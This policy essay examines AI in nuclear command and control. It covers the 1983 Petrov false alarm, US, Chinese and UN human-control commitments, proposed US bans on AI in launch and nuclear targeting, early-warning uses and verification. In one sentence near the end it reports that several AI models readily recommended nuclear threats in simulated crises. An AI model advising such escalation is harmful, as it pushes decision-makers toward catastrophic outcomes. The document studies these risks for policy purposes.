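Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad.

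Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He knew the system well and did not trust it, because it was new and he thought its makers had rushed it into service. He also expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Operators watching the satellite's picture saw no rocket exhaust. Radar detected nothing either, though at first this proved little, because missiles from America would not yet have risen above its horizon.

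The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later reduced the problem by checking the satellite's data against data from a satellite in a different orbit. The army reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his log during the alarm, although he explained that he'd had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

The Petrov case shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning under great pressure, but it does not prove, as people often claim, that a human must stay in control of nuclear weapons. Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellite's warning, and much of his skill lay in knowing how the system might fail. An officer who had only the warning would have had to guess. Petrov later said that colleagues with more conventional military training might have reported an attack, in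 which case the outcome depended on who was on duty.

A computer could have reached the same answer if its programmers had set it not to accept any warning of fewer than, say, 50 missiles until radar confirmed it. The case is therefore better evidence for requiring independent confirmation than for relying on human judgment. But such a rule would fail if an enemy began with five missiles, perhaps to destroy the leadership, whereas a person might notice other signs of that plan.

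We also do not know what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars. One success is also weak evidence of how often people get this right. By the method used earlier for clean test runs, it is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 percent. Counting the American alarms of 1979 and June 1980 as two more successes lowers the limit to 63 percent. Even that limit may be too low, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might not have been recorded.

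### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a nearly identical statement that year. The word "informing" could extend the commitment beyond the launch itself to early warning and advice. None of the three governments has publicly explained which actions count as critical.

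When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step.

Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders to the missile forces after an attack has destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still has to act before Perimeter sends the order. If so, there are humans in the loop, but they would be cut off from everyone who could explain what was happening.

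The General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025 went further than any of these statements. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and expressed concern that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to decide. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

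Three governments voted against a resolution demanding human control even though they have their own human-control policies. One possible reason is that the resolution covers the whole system and urges them to publish how they apply the principle. The United States also joined Russia in opposing a more general resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

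American law is weaker than the American policy statement. The defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions", but it sets no penalty or procedure. Guidance issued under Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 forbade agencies to remove the human from the loop, but the president rescinded it in June 2026. Its replacement may contain the same rule.

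The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would turn part of the policy into a prohibition by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023, and Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a similar one in March. Her bill would leave the decision "solely with the Commander in Chief", according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

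| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Choice of nuclear targets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statements | Covered | Covered where "critical" | Covered where "critical" | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | None |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Human action needed to carry it out | Only the checking of orders | Not covered | Policy statement |
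| Senate committee's bill | AI banned | Not covered | Not covered | Binding if enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill | AI banned from carrying it out | No ban | AI banned | Binding if enacted |

### How AI could shape a decision it does not make

A president could make the launch decision alone and still depend on software for everything that led up to it. A model might classify flashes on a satellite image as missiles, estimate where they would land and display three possible responses. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may get a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Even if the menu left out "wait for radar", the launch decision would still count as human-controlled under every commitment in the table.

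Many analysts therefore think governments have promised the easy part. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine anyway, and that AI raises the risk of war through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, concludes that ruling out AI control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. That seems slightly too dismissive, because a ban that requires little of governments today would still be useful if a future government, afraid of losing its leaders in a surprise attack, considered automating retaliation.

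Ordinary targeting software could also start a nuclear crisis. An air base may hold both conventional aircraft and nuclear bombers, and a system such as Maven could nominate it as a target in a conventional war. The country that owns the base might see the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. None of the commitments clearly covers nominating such a target, because the strike would not use a nuclear weapon.

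### Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2026 would close one of these gaps. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", or to carry out a launch or detonation. The committee left the targeting ban out of its own bill.

The case for the ban is that the choice of target largely determines what a nuclear strike means. A strike on a remote missile field and one on a command bunker near a capital could lead to very different wars. Target lists also take years to prepare, so a president with ten minutes can do little more than choose among plans others drew up. A faulty judgement built into those plans would be almost impossible to catch in that time.

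But the bill does not define "selection". Planners might use AI to find mobile launchers in satellite images, rank them by importance and pass the top 20 to an officer, who adds them to a nuclear plan. The Pentagon could say that the officer selected the targets. Under a stricter reading, the ranking would be part of the selection, but that reading might also forbid software that only alerts planners when a building has become a hospital. Congress could help by allowing AI to remove targets or flag errors, but banning it from proposing targets.

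The text is also inconsistent. One section bans AI in nuclear targeting and launch, while another lists the same uses among "high-consequence" applications that an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs may approve. González, a commentator quoted in the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, says it is misleading to suggest the legislation will "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That is fair for much of the bill, since lethal targeting software would need only an official's approval. It is less true of nuclear weapons, because the ban says the department "may not" use AI in these ways and provides no exception. Still, the drafters should delete the overlap before someone relies on it.

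Using AI for early warning would remain lawful. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but the list of uses that the defence secretary must put in that category includes only targeting and launch. The secretary would therefore largely decide whether a new warning model needed senior approval.

### The case for AI in early warning

There are good reasons to leave early warning out of a ban. Early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches with some automation, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how staff process, verify and present the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. If assessment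 took two minutes instead of five, a president with eight minutes to decide would have eleven. A model might also have recognised the sunlit clouds mistaken for missiles in 1983, if its training had included something like them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes a similar argument for less dramatic tasks, such as planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. These uses carry less risk because staff usually have time to check the result.

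Early warning is difficult because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm in ten years, and that the chance of attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. An alarm on such a day is false more than 99 percent of the time. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is real about 78 percent of the time. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that figure would rise to 97 percent.

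Having a tenth as many false alarms would be worthwhile, but leaders would have good reason to believe each one, and automation bias could make them trust it even more. The remaining errors would also probably be strange ones the engineers had not foreseen. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has warned that combining data from many sources "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

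If one model reads both satellite and radar data and gives a single verdict, a fault in it can produce the false confirmation that using two kinds of sensor is meant to prevent. Separate models for each kind of sensor would be safer, as long as the engineers did not train them on the same simulated attacks. Staff would also need a way to contact the sensor sites directly, as NORAD staff did in 1979.

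Another possibility is to let AI cast doubt on a warning but never raise the alert level. For example, it could flag a supposed launch for review because it coincides with low sunlight. However, an enemy might try to make a real attack resemble a false alarm, and a country that doubted the warning would lose time. The delay matters less to a country whose hidden submarines could retaliate after an attack than to one whose missiles would all be destroyed on the ground. Models that advise on the response call for even more caution, since several models readily recommended nuclear threats in the simulated crises described earlier.

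### Whether anyone could check

The Federation of American Scientists points out that states may have no way to verify each other's human control. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from outside whether a warning officer relies on a model or whether software drafted the president's options. To prove human control, a state would have to open its most secret software to an adversary, who could look for weaknesses in it.

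Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers, regular reports on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards escalation. The reports are the most realistic proposal. Independent auditors would face even more of the secrecy that already limits audits of conventional targeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its own safeguards with AI in mind, which does not require giving foreigners access.

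Presidents Trump and Xi set up a channel in September 2026 for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published that November by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still found no formal commitments to renounce letting AI make launch decisions. Perry World House is fairly hopeful about an agreement, partly because much military AI has commercial origins, so governments could refer to public testing standards without revealing a classified programme.

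Verification matters most when a state would gain by cheating. A government has little to gain from secretly letting a machine start a nuclear war, so a promise not to do so may hold without inspectors. It has much more to gain from AI that finds an enemy's mobile missiles or gives faster warning of an attack, so a promise to give up such AI would be hard to believe. States can still make each other safer without that promise. In the early 1960s, American officials let their Soviet counterparts know about coded locks for nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviets would fit them too, because Americans would also be safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without permission.
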